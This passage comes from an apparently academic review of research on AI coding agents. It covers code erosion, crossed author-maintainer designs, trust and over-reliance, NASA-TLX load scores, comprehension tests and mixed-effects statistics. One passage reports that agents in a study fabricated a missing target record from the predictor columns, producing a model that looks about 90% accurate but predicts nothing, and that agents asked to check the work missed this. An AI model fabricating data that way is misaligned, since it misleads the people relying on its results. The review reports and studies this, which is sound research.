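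The agents never see the hidden tests, which include all the tests from earlier stages. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% when tests from earlier stages were excluded. The models' average pass rate on basic requirements fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a mass,

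mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the mass of functions with complexity above 10 divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and four with complexity 4 and 25 lines. Their masses are 160 and four times 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. The agents' code averaged 68%, against 34% in 473 human-written Python projects, and it rose in 77% of runs, against 53% of the human projects. With Claude Opus 4.7, the main function of one program grew from 38 lines to 240.

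Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code as in human code, but the steps they compare differ in size. A stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit in a human project may change one line. The human projects were also solving different problems, and the team had removed problems from the benchmark that leading agents could solve in one go. Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered erosion from the start, by 58% for GPT 5.5, but didn't generally stop it from growing.

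The cost per stage more than doubled over the course of a problem, but even the most expensive model averaged only $3.17 a stage, or little more than a minute of a developer's time at $150 an hour. Failures cost far more, because a person then has to find the fault in code that nobody has read. Orlanski and colleagues cite a second benchmark, EvoClaw, in which agents work through 98 linked milestones and the pass rate falls from 80% to 38%. Agents have improved since these tests, and newer ones may keep passing for longer.

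### Crossing who writes with who maintains

Borg and colleagues had only people maintain the code, and Patel and colleagues had only agents do it. A crossed design combines every kind of author with every kind of maintainer. In an invented example, each cell gives the share of later changes that pass hidden tests:

| | Developer maintains | Agent maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wrote the code | 70% | 60% |
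| Agent wrote the code | 55% | 65% |

Agent-written code is 15 points worse when developers maintain it and 5 points better when agents do. An experiment with only developers as maintainers would lead the shop to reject agent-written code, and one with only agents would lead it to do the opposite. Averaging the two effects gives a 5-point disadvantage, which is wrong for both groups. The difference between the two effects, 20 points here, is called an interaction, and a study can estimate it only by testing all four combinations of who writes the code and who maintains it.

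A full study would add developers working with AI as a third kind of author and maintainer, making nine author-maintainer pairings. Each kind of author would write perhaps ten versions of the same program, because a single version might be unusually good or bad. Researchers should have the authors correct any versions that fail the tests and count the time as repair, because discarding those versions would favor the authors who fail most often. Each version would then go to a randomly chosen maintainer of each kind, who would make several changes in a row. After each change, researchers would record human minutes, money spent and hidden-test results.

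Patel and colleagues left out people maintaining agent-written code because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. With 30 versions, the two kinds of maintainer that involve a person would require 60 people. At six hours each and $150 an hour, they would cost $54,000, not counting pay for anyone writing the first versions.

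## Measuring trust, mental effort and understanding

The cost of maintaining a change depends partly on what the developer noticed and understood when accepting it. If the shop's developer merges an agent's discount fix without reading it, she saves time, but she may miss a fault and will know less when the next bug report arrives. Hidden tests on the fix can't measure how carefully she checked it or what she learned, so researchers who want to know that have to study the developer as well as the code.

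### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a tool will do a job well. Reliance is what people do with the tool's output, such as accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching people work or reading their logs. Trust and reliance don't always match. One developer may trust an agent but write the payment code by hand because she will have to answer for any mistake. Another may distrust the agent but accept all its code because she can't read the programming language.

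Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, measured trust with a four-item scale. Twenty professionals at a large technology company rated their trust in AI for data-science tasks, their trust in AI without human oversight, and their comfort with delegating such tasks in general and when the stakes are high. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1). Consistent answers don't guarantee that the scale measures trust, and the two items about delegation are closer to a plan to rely on AI than to a belief about it.

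The participants then had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Those with more trust were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied (0.53). Their work was not clearly more complete or valid when the researchers graded it, but with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

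Participants also rated beforehand how involved they usually are when they work with AI, on a five-level scale from leaving everything to the agent to full human involvement. Two researchers rated the recorded sessions on the same scale. The 12 participants with less data-science expertise were on average 1.1 levels less involved than they had said, while the eight experts were about as involved as they had said. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task, since the question was about their usual work. Even so, a study that only asked novices how much they delegate would probably have underestimated it.

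### Counting over-reliance

Suppose an AI tool makes 100 suggestions to a developer, and 80 of them are right.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

She accepted 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions, so her rate of over-reliance (accepting wrong AI output) is 60%. She rejected 4 of the 80 correct ones, so her rate of under-reliance (rejecting correct output) is 5%. Her overall acceptance rate, the figure available from usage logs, is 88%, which looks reasonable for a tool that is right 80% of the time. If she had accepted 88 suggestions at random, about 18 would have been wrong, so her judgement helps, but she still accepts most of the wrong suggestions.

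If the tool improves to 95 right suggestions out of 100 and her habits don't change, she will accept about 90 right ones and 3 wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is still 60%, but only a quarter as many errors reach the codebase. Researchers should therefore report the number of accepted errors as well as the rate.

Over-reliance also becomes harder to measure as tools improve, because participants see fewer wrong suggestions. With 20 wrong suggestions, the 95% confidence interval around an observed rate of 60% runs from about 39% to 78%, and with five it would be almost useless. Researchers can plant wrong suggestions, but then participants are using a worse tool than the one they know and may become suspicious.

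Ma and colleagues instead chose a task likely to lead the AI to make a mistake of its own. Their data did not record who had left the company, and the instructions stated this. In trials before the study, agents given all the instructions at once made up the missing record from the same columns they then used to predict it. The resulting model appears about 90% accurate but has no predictive value. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 produced one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

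An agent's pull request can contain dozens of decisions, so researchers studying agents also have to choose what counts as one act of reliance. They could record whether the developer approved each file, whether she opened it first, and whether she ran the program. *Beyond the Prompt* distinguishes asking an agent to check its work from checking it oneself. In its sample of ten experienced developers, the two groups that most often asked the agent to check spent the least time running tests on the command line. One of those groups was a single person, so the finding is a reason to record both behaviours but doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

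### Asking people how hard they worked

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a person. Most coding studies measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about 40 years old. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Higher scores mean more load, so the performance scale runs from success (low) to failure (high).

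The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the participant also picks the scale in each of the 15 pairs that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it.

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 3 | 150 |
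| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 840 |

The raw score for these answers is 260/6, or 43, and the weighted score is 840/15, or 56. Some studies, such as *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugging tool, leave out physical demand because programming involves so little of it. Without it, the same answers would average 50.

This doesn't matter within a study that uses one formula throughout, but it makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports weighted scores of about 64 for traditional coding, 54 for AI-assisted coding and 56 for a simulation of vibe coding. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports raw scores on a scale of 0 to 20, with an average of 10.0 for GitHub Copilot on one kind of task, which equals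 50 out of 100. This doesn't show that Copilot users in the second study worked less hard than the AI users in the first.

Participants should answer straight after each task, before they learn whether their code passed the hidden tests, because the result would affect their ratings of performance and frustration. Asking later about AI in general can give the opposite answer. In *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP logged 382 ordinary work tasks over four days in 2025 and rated the load of each from 1 to 7. Tasks with AI scored about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjusting for task length and type (mainly development, collaboration or something else). Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort.

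Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people base general judgements on recent or memorable experiences. Alternatively, developers may have used AI for their harder tasks, and adjusting for three broad kinds of work would not remove that difference. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day. Randomly assigning each task to AI or no AI would separate these explanations.

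### When a lower score is good news

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, PACIS 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot in an experiment with 24 developers: Ask mode, which answers questions in a chat, and Agent mode, which does the work itself. The tasks were the kind a newcomer to an existing codebase would get. With the agent, the average completion time was 61.7% shorter and the NASA-TLX workload score was 57.4% lower, but the code was not significantly more correct.

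A lower workload can mean that a tool took over the tedious parts of the job, or that the developer stopped paying attention. If the shop's developer gives the discount bug to an agent and approves the result unread, she will report little mental demand, effort or frustration, and she will rate her performance as good because she believes the bug is fixed. In Appelt and Glauben's interaction data, developers shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision, which suggests some disengagement. Appelt and Glauben also raise over-reliance and the loss of skills as concerns.

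When a developer's workload falls, researchers need a second measurement, such as how many planted faults she catches, to tell whether the tool has helped her or she has disengaged. If she still catches the faults, the tool has helped, but if she catches fewer, she has probably stopped checking.

The PACIS result is still promising for agents, because saving a lot of time with no obvious loss of correctness is valuable even if the developers were only supervising. But 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate change in correctness in either direction. All of them also had AI, so the experiment can't show how much easier either mode is than coding by hand.

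### Measuring effort without asking

Physiological measures don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long, electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain, and wristbands record heart rate, sweat and skin temperature.

In studies of AI coding, eye tracking could show whether a developer read a faulty line in an agent's changes before approving them, though not whether she understood it. A screen recording can show how long the changes were on display, but she may have been looking elsewhere. Eye trackers are expensive and need careful calibration, so they are more practical in a laboratory than in an office.

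Wristbands are easier to wear at work, but in a study at SAP they added little to predictions of how demanding developers had found a task. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues tested 11 wristband measures, and only variation in skin temperature improved the predictions. It explained another 1.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 9.1% for the kind of task. The heart-rate data were good enough to use for only 263 of the 382 tasks. Movement, stress and a warm room all affect such signals, so a wristband can't replace the questionnaire.

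White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tried a cheaper method that researchers have long used to study distracted driving. Participants wear a small motor on the arm or shoulder that vibrates every three to five seconds, and they press a button on their thumb whenever they feel it. The more mental capacity the main task takes up, the more slowly they respond. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini chatbot available and three without, and then answered questions without AI.

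The students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the AI condition, and still 6.9% more slowly during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. Their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between conditions. White and colleagues conclude that the students didn't notice the extra effort, much as developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down.

That may be right, but a non-significant result from 20 students can't show that they felt no difference. The AI condition also gave them a second screen and a conversation to follow, so the slower reactions may reflect divided attention more than harder thinking about the code. White and colleagues did remove the periods when students were typing to the chatbot, and including them would have raised the estimate to 13.5%. The effort brought no visible benefit, as quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and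 3.23 without. But students got full marks on about half the tasks, so the quiz was too easy to detect much of a difference.

### What developers know about their own code

Comprehension tests measure whether someone understands a program. Participants can answer questions about it, explain it aloud, find faults in it or extend it. Usually they all get the same program. After an experiment with AI, though, each participant has written a different one, and researchers want to know how well participants understand their own.

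Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, dealt with this by having a language model write questions about each participant's code. They asked 54 computer-science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that couldn't see their code and would give only a few generic lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers didn't tell the students that questions would follow.

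The agent users finished the game more quickly and met more of its requirements. They did much worse on most of the questions.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

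The largest gap is on recognising one's own snippet, which tests memory more than understanding because both snippets do the same thing. The agent users also had more to remember, because their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines against 83 for the other group. The groups were level on the effect of a change, which is arguably the most useful thing for a maintainer to know. But forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap on what a piece of code is for, because participants could see the code when they answered.

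Next, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, now using only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did about 4 percentage points better, with an interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment doesn't show which group was better prepared.

Balepur and colleagues explain the near-tie as two effects that roughly cancel out. In their statistical model, the agent users gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference in comprehension, because the researchers randomized only the tools. Something else, such as motivation, could have influenced the students' understanding, the quality of their first version and the extension.

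The students' scores also seemed to depend on how they used the agent. The seven who sometimes accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for the six who sometimes sent another prompt without reviewing the last edits. The first group had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before they started, so reviewing the edits may not explain the difference.

The study covers students, one small game and a 2025 model. The comparison group had some AI help, so it isn't a human-only condition. Language models wrote the questions and graded the games, although the researchers checked samples of both and found few errors.

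### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured understanding with a fault-finding test that works for any program. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java function by hand and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's own functions and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. They kept the test secret until then so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

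| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants knew the code they had written with AI less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than a stranger's code. The first difference is less certain, because the gap in time per fault between hand-written and AI-assisted code only just reached significance (p = 0.043). Memory played a part, as participants said they had simply remembered the original line for 59% of the faults they found in hand-written code and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code.

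Writing the function took 14.5 minutes with AI and 24.7 without, but the later search for faults took 30 seconds longer for participants who had used AI. At that rate, about 20 searches would use up the roughly ten minutes saved, though participants would also miss more faults in each search. Oertel and colleagues call the missing knowledge "cognitive debt", by analogy with technical debt. One participant admitted to stopping once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self". On these figures the debt is small, but it could well be larger in a real codebase, where a fault may depend on code in ten other files.

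Participants judged their understanding more accurately than people tend to judge their speed. In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, people who rated their understanding higher also did better on the tests. A questionnaire is therefore a reasonable substitute when researchers can't run a comprehension test. It is imprecise, though, because 18 of the 33 people whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed gave the same rating to hand-written and AI-assisted code.

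### Finishing the task and understanding it

Passing the tests and understanding the code are separate outcomes. In *Beyond the Prompt*, ten developers used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application and then explained their changes. One passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for the explanations, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed 31 tests but scored 10 for the explanations. The two measures agreed for the other eight.

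Ma and colleagues found a trade-off between finishing the work and understanding it. They scored participants' understanding with questions such as what their model used in place of a missing record. The seven people who understood their work best had finished 30% of the assignment on average, while the other eleven who were scored had finished 76%. Two designers handed in complete work but could answer none of the questions. Experts scored higher than novices (51% against 22%), but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of these three had given the job to several subagents and run out of time before reading what they produced.

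The 30-minute limit probably sharpened the trade-off, because reading the agent's work took time away from finishing it. An expert with a full day might manage both. Participants also chose their own way of working, so the study can't show that staying involved would have taught the novices as much as it seemed to teach the experts. One novice spent the session asking the agent sensible questions, built almost nothing and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

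### Learning new skills

Understanding a program is different from learning a skill that carries over to other programs. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skill learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 mostly junior engineers two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

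Anthropic, where the study was done, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%. InfoQ (2026) describes this as 17% lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group 25, a difference that could easily be chance. So the AI users learned less and saved little or no time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task, and The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that dealing with them apparently helped.

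Within the AI group, people who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so motivation may explain some of the difference, since an engineer who wants to understand a library may learn more with any tool.

Other research suggests that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But here too, participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them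 may explain the result.

Researchers have to randomise how people use AI to find out whether that causes the difference. A trial could compare no AI, an assistant that only explains, and an agent that writes the code. Balepur and colleagues did part of this by restricting what their chatbot would do, so their comparison of comprehension is stronger evidence than the patterns among Shen and Tamkin's AI users. Balepur's team did not test whether the chatbot users had learned more about web programming in general.

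### Does understanding matter if agents do the later work?

Most comprehension experiments take the AI away at the end. Few employers would do that, and an agent can find every use of a function in seconds, so it matters little if a developer forgets the function's name. Cooper, in *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, argues that agents now succeed more than 80% of the time, so they can start to do short tasks, and increasingly longer ones, without human review. Developers already depend on compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and hardly anyone reads their output. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked why anyone should learn all this when the AI can build it.

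The comparison between coding agents and compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler follows a precise definition of the language, while an agent has to guess what a vague bug report means. If it guesses wrong, the code may still run without errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, the flawed models had high reported accuracy, and only someone who knew how they worked had reason to doubt it. Two participants asked agents to check the work, and the agents also missed the flaw. Those agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer language models might catch the flaw, but a person would still have to decide which flaws matter.

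Both sides may be right about different kinds of understanding. To direct an agent, the shop's developer has to know that a discount applies once per order, that customers can pay with gift cards, and how to test both. She may not need to know which function does the subtraction. The agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming* lost much of this detailed knowledge of the code, but they could predict the effects of a change to the game as well as the chatbot users could. If that pattern holds in larger systems, quizzes about names and snippets exaggerate the harm. It may not hold, because people can picture a whole board game but not a million lines of code.

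Researchers could test this directly. They would give every participant the same unfamiliar code and have a randomly chosen half study it until they pass a comprehension test. Everyone would then direct an agent to make the next few changes, and the researchers would record how many faults each participant accepted and how many hours they worked, including time spent studying the code. If both groups accepted the same number of faults, the studying would have been wasted, at least for changes of that kind.

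## Statistical models for differences between developers and tasks

Most experiments on AI coding, like the one on studying code before directing an agent, give several tasks to each developer and the same task to several developers. As with the shop's 240 bugs, several tasks by one developer provide less information than the same number of tasks by different developers. Results for the same task are also related, because a hard bug slows down everyone who gets it. Ordinary tests such as the t-test assume that measurements are independent, so they can badly misstate the strength of the evidence.

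Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use a cat food example to illustrate the problem of repeated measurements from the same subjects. A manufacturer compares two recipes over 56 meals. The cats eat about 14 grams more of recipe 2 per meal, and a t-test gives p = 0.09. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the 56 meals came from only seven cats. It is also stronger in one respect, because every cat ate both recipes, so the analysis can account for some cats eating more than others regardless of recipe. But if cats differ in which recipe they prefer, results from seven cats may not reliably predict what another cat will prefer.

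A coding study's results may not hold for other developers or other tasks, since tasks differ as much as people do. Psychologists began to take their test materials seriously after a 1973 paper by Clark, who argued that a result from one set of words may not hold for other words. Similarly, a result from one set of bugs may not hold for other bugs.

### A mixed-effects model, term by term

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates an average effect and also how much participants and tasks vary around it. For completion times it can be written as

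log(time) = a + b·AI + D + K + (d + k)·AI + e

where AI is 1 if the developer may use AI and 0 if not. Suppose the shop's developer fixes the discount bug with AI, and that we somehow know every term.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Average without AI | 4.00 | 55 min |
| D | She is faster than most developers | −0.20 | 45 min |
| K | This bug is easier than most | −0.30 | 33 min |
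| b | Average effect of AI | −0.22 | 27 min |
| d | She gains more from AI than most | −0.10 | 24 min |
| k | AI helps less with this bug than with most | +0.15 | 28 min |
| e | Everything else, such as a bad night's sleep | +0.25 | 36 min |

Statisticians call a and b fixed effects, because they would be the same if someone repeated the study with other developers and bugs. D, K, d and k are random effects, because they would differ with the developers and bugs drawn for another study. D and K are random intercepts, which shift the starting point, and d and k are random slopes, which change the effect of AI. The last term, e, is the residual.

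Researchers seldom care about D for a particular developer, so the regression estimates a, b and the standard deviation of each of the other terms. Those standard deviations are also useful results. For example, if AI's effect averages −0.22 and varies across developers with a standard deviation of 0.25, AI changes the time taken by between −51% and +31% for about 95% of developers, and it slows down roughly one in five.

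### Why researchers take the logarithm of time

Most tasks take about an hour and a few take all day, so those few would dominate an average of raw minutes. It is also more plausible that AI saves a constant percentage of the time than that it saves the same ten minutes on a 15-minute fix and a five-hour one. Modeling the logarithm of time reduces the influence of the longest tasks and turns a constant percentage change into a constant difference. Subtracting 0.22 from the natural log of a time multiplies the time by e^−0.22, or 0.80, so the task takes 20% less time. Adding 0.22 multiplies it by 1.25. The same conversion turns the ends of a confidence interval into percentages.

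The 20% describes a typical task. It also describes the total hours only if times are equally spread out with and without AI, a condition that Becker and colleagues state for their own estimate. Suppose that the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 without AI but 0.8 with it, because the AI sometimes leads a developer astray for an afternoon. The ratio of average times is then

0.80 × e^((0.8² − 0.5²)/2) = 0.80 × 1.22 = 0.98

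and nearly all of the saving disappears. Researchers can check for this by comparing the spread of the residuals in the two conditions.

### One crossover, worked through

In a hypothetical study, 24 developers each do four of 12 tasks, two with AI and two without. Each task goes to eight developers, four of whom may use AI, for a total of 96 attempts. The effect of AI has a standard deviation of 0.25 across developers and 0.30 across tasks, and the residual standard deviation is 0.50. The estimated average effect is −0.22.

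Every developer and every task appears equally often in both conditions, so D and K cancel out. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is

√(0.25²/24 + 0.30²/12 + 4 × 0.50²/96) = √(0.0026 + 0.0075 + 0.0104) = 0.143

The 95% confidence interval is −0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.143, or −0.50 to 0.06. The effect of AI could range from a 39% reduction in time to a 6% increase, so the result isn't statistically significant.

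If a researcher assumes that AI helps every developer equally on every task, only the last part of the formula remains. The standard error falls to 0.102, the interval runs from 34% less time to 2% less, and the result looks significant. If AI had no effect on average, this analysis would still find a significant effect about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Software that fits the simpler regression would usually count some of the missing variation as residual and report a standard error of about 0.11. That would make the result in this example borderline, but the standard error would still be too small.

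Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that the value of a crossover depends on how strongly two measurements of the same person are correlated. If their correlation is r, a crossover in which everyone works once in each condition needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial in which each person does one task in one condition. With r = 0.6, that is a fifth as many. Tasks of very different difficulty lower r and so reduce this advantage.

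### More developers or more tasks

With 12 tasks, the middle term of the formula stays at 0.0075 however many developers join the study, so the standard error can't fall below √0.0075, or about 0.087. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out that the same problem arises when researchers test a therapy, because they want to know whether it works for other patients and with other therapists.

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. If AI's true average effect is −0.22 and the standard deviations are as above, the formula gives these figures:

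| Developers | Tasks | Attempts | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 96 | 0.143 | 34% |
| 48 | 12 | 192 | 0.118 | 46% |
| 24 | 48 | 192 | 0.098 | 61% |
| 48 | 48 | 384 | 0.076 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 12 | Unlimited | 0.087 | 72% |

The usual target is 80% power, which 12 tasks can never reach in this example, however many developers take part. Doubling the number of attempts helps more if the extra attempts come from new tasks than if they come from new developers. Researchers tend to add developers instead, because a good task with hidden tests can take days to write, while another developer costs a few hours' pay. These figures depend on guessed standard deviations, so studies should publish their own.

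Peng and colleagues asked every developer in their trial to build the same web server. A trial with a single task cannot show how AI's effect varies between tasks, so their confidence interval applies only to that web server. METR's first trial covered 246 different issues but had only 16 developers, so its results are harder to generalise to other developers than to other tasks.

### A finding that depended on its 20 questions

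In their work on human-AI synergy, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed older data on one-way AI advice. One of the three tasks was a set of 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People with the AI got 69.3% right, compared with 65.0% for the AI alone and 58.2% for people alone.

That holds for those 20 questions. A mixed model that treats them as a sample gave nearly the same estimated advantage over the better partner, 4.2 percentage points, but its interval included zero (−2.1 to 9.9). For the two tasks of judging whether reviews were positive, which had 50 questions each, the intervals stayed above zero, with advantages of 3.6 points (1.0 to 6.6) and 4.8 points (1.0 to 7.2).

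The loss on questions that the AI got wrong did generalise on all three tasks, and was 14.1 points on the LSAT questions. The interval for the LSAT advantage is arguably still too narrow, because the calculation fixes the AI's accuracy at 13 out of 20. On another set of 20 questions, the AI could easily get five or nine wrong instead of seven. A coding benchmark with 20 tasks has the same weakness, even if hundreds of developers take part.

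### Pass or fail, and counts of warnings

A task that a developer either passes or fails has no time to put on the left of the equation. The usual solution is a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·AI + D + K + (d + k)·AI

where p is the chance of passing. In CentaurEval, by Luo and colleagues, participants passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with AI. The odds are 17/73 and 28/62, the second is 1.94 times the first, and the log of 1.94 is 0.66. That would be the estimate of b without any of the other terms. Including them usually gives a larger b, since it then describes the change for one developer on one task.

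An odds ratio is easy to misread because its effect on the chance of passing depends on the starting chance. Multiplying the odds by 1.94 raises a 19% chance to 31%, a 50% chance to 66%, and a 90% chance to 95%. Augmentation and complementarity are differences between average scores, so researchers should convert the regression's results into predicted chances of passing for each condition, average those over developers and tasks, and then subtract.

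Counts of warnings need another version, because they can't be negative and most changes have none. A regression for counts models the log of the expected number:

log(expected warnings) = log(lines) + a + b·AI + D + K + (d + k)·AI

If b is 0.18, the code has e^0.18 = 1.20 times as many warnings per line with AI, or 20% more. Leaving out log(lines) gives the effect on total warnings per task, which is what matters if AI writes longer code. Poisson regression, the simplest regression for counts, assumes that the variance equals the mean. Warnings are much more clustered than that, with a few changes producing dozens, so its intervals would be too narrow. Negative binomial regression is usually safer because it has an extra term for the clustering.

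### Agents have no developer term

When an agent works alone, nobody's skill affects the result, so D and d drop out. The task terms stay. Riedl and Weidmann handle this by giving each condition its own equation and fitting them all together. In simplified form:

| Condition | Log odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Person alone | average + person's ability − difficulty for people |
| AI model alone | average + how easy the question is for the AI |
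| Person with AI | average + a share of the person's ability + skill with AI + terms for the question |

The study gave each question to each AI model 50 times to measure the model's accuracy on it. The models tended to be less accurate on questions that were harder for people, with a correlation between human difficulty and accuracy of −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for the weaker Llama model. These correlations are moderate, so the questions that were hard for people only partly overlapped with those that were hard for AI, and a team can gain from the difference. A person's skill at the questions had about half as much effect with AI as without it (0.46 against 1 on the log-odds scale).

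Repeated runs can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose an agent tries 12 tasks 50 times each and passes half of the 600 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of its pass rate would be 2 percentage points. But if the pass rate has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, because the agent nearly always solves some and almost never solves others, the standard error is about 10 points. Repeating the runs gives a precise pass rate for each of the 12 tasks but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do on a new one. A study with a model-only condition should therefore fit task terms for the agent's runs as well as the developers'.

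### Practice, order and carry-over

A crossover also needs terms for the order of work. Adding p·session to the equation, where session is 0 for the first session and 1 for the second, lets the regression estimate how much faster people get with practice. Another term can compare developers who had AI first with those who had it second.

Experimenters often leave these differences out of their statistical models. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments from papers that cite guidelines Vegas and two colleagues published in 2015. The guidelines recommend mixed models and name four threats: practice or tiredness, a favourable order of conditions, differences between people, and carry-over from one condition to the next. Across the 67 experiments, experimenters ignored 47% of the threats altogether and modelled 24%, and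 no analysis modelled all four. The median experiment had 21 participants. Papers that don't cite the guidelines probably handle these threats worse.

Carry-over is the hardest problem to deal with. In a study with two groups and two sessions, no regression can separate it from a difference between the groups or an AI effect that changes from one session to the next. Adding a group that uses AI in both sessions and one that never uses it lets researchers measure the effect of practice on its own.

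Some researchers test for order effects first and drop the terms if nothing is significant. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a field study of GitHub Copilot, found no significant difference in task times between its two controlled sessions or its two groups, and so pooled the data. Its mixed models still included terms for participants and tasks. But a test in a small study can easily miss a practice effect big enough to matter, and keeping the session in the regression has almost no downside.

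### How many differences to estimate

Barr and colleagues argue that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every random effect the design allows. Their simulations show that regressions with only random intercepts produce far too many false positives when people or items differ in how they respond to the treatment.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that this protection makes real effects harder to detect. They simulated an experiment with 50 people, 20 items and 2,000 reaction times, in which the true effect was 25 milliseconds and didn't vary. Over 10,000 repetitions, the regression with only intercepts detected the effect 45.5% of the time and the maximal one 36.4%. When there was no effect, the maximal regression gave false positives 3.0% of the time, below the intended 5%. They recommend starting with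 every term and removing those that the data don't support, using a lenient threshold for keeping terms.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both agree that leaving real variation out of a model produces false positives, and both accept that a regression too complex for the data must be simplified. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of foreign accents, still lists the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two main philosophies, so psychologists haven't settled on one.

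For AI coding, the case for keeping d and k seems stronger. In the larger simulation by Matuschek and colleagues, removing terms clearly helped only when the effect's standard deviation was below about 13% of the residual's. The worked crossover uses invented ratios of 50% for developers and 60% for tasks, but real effects are unlikely to be constant, since an agent can fix one bug in a minute and make the next one worse. A study with 96 attempts also has little chance of detecting variation that is large enough to matter, so choosing terms based on the data would often remove ones that belong in the model.

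Published studies often leave it out. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues print the formula for their ratings of mental load at SAP:

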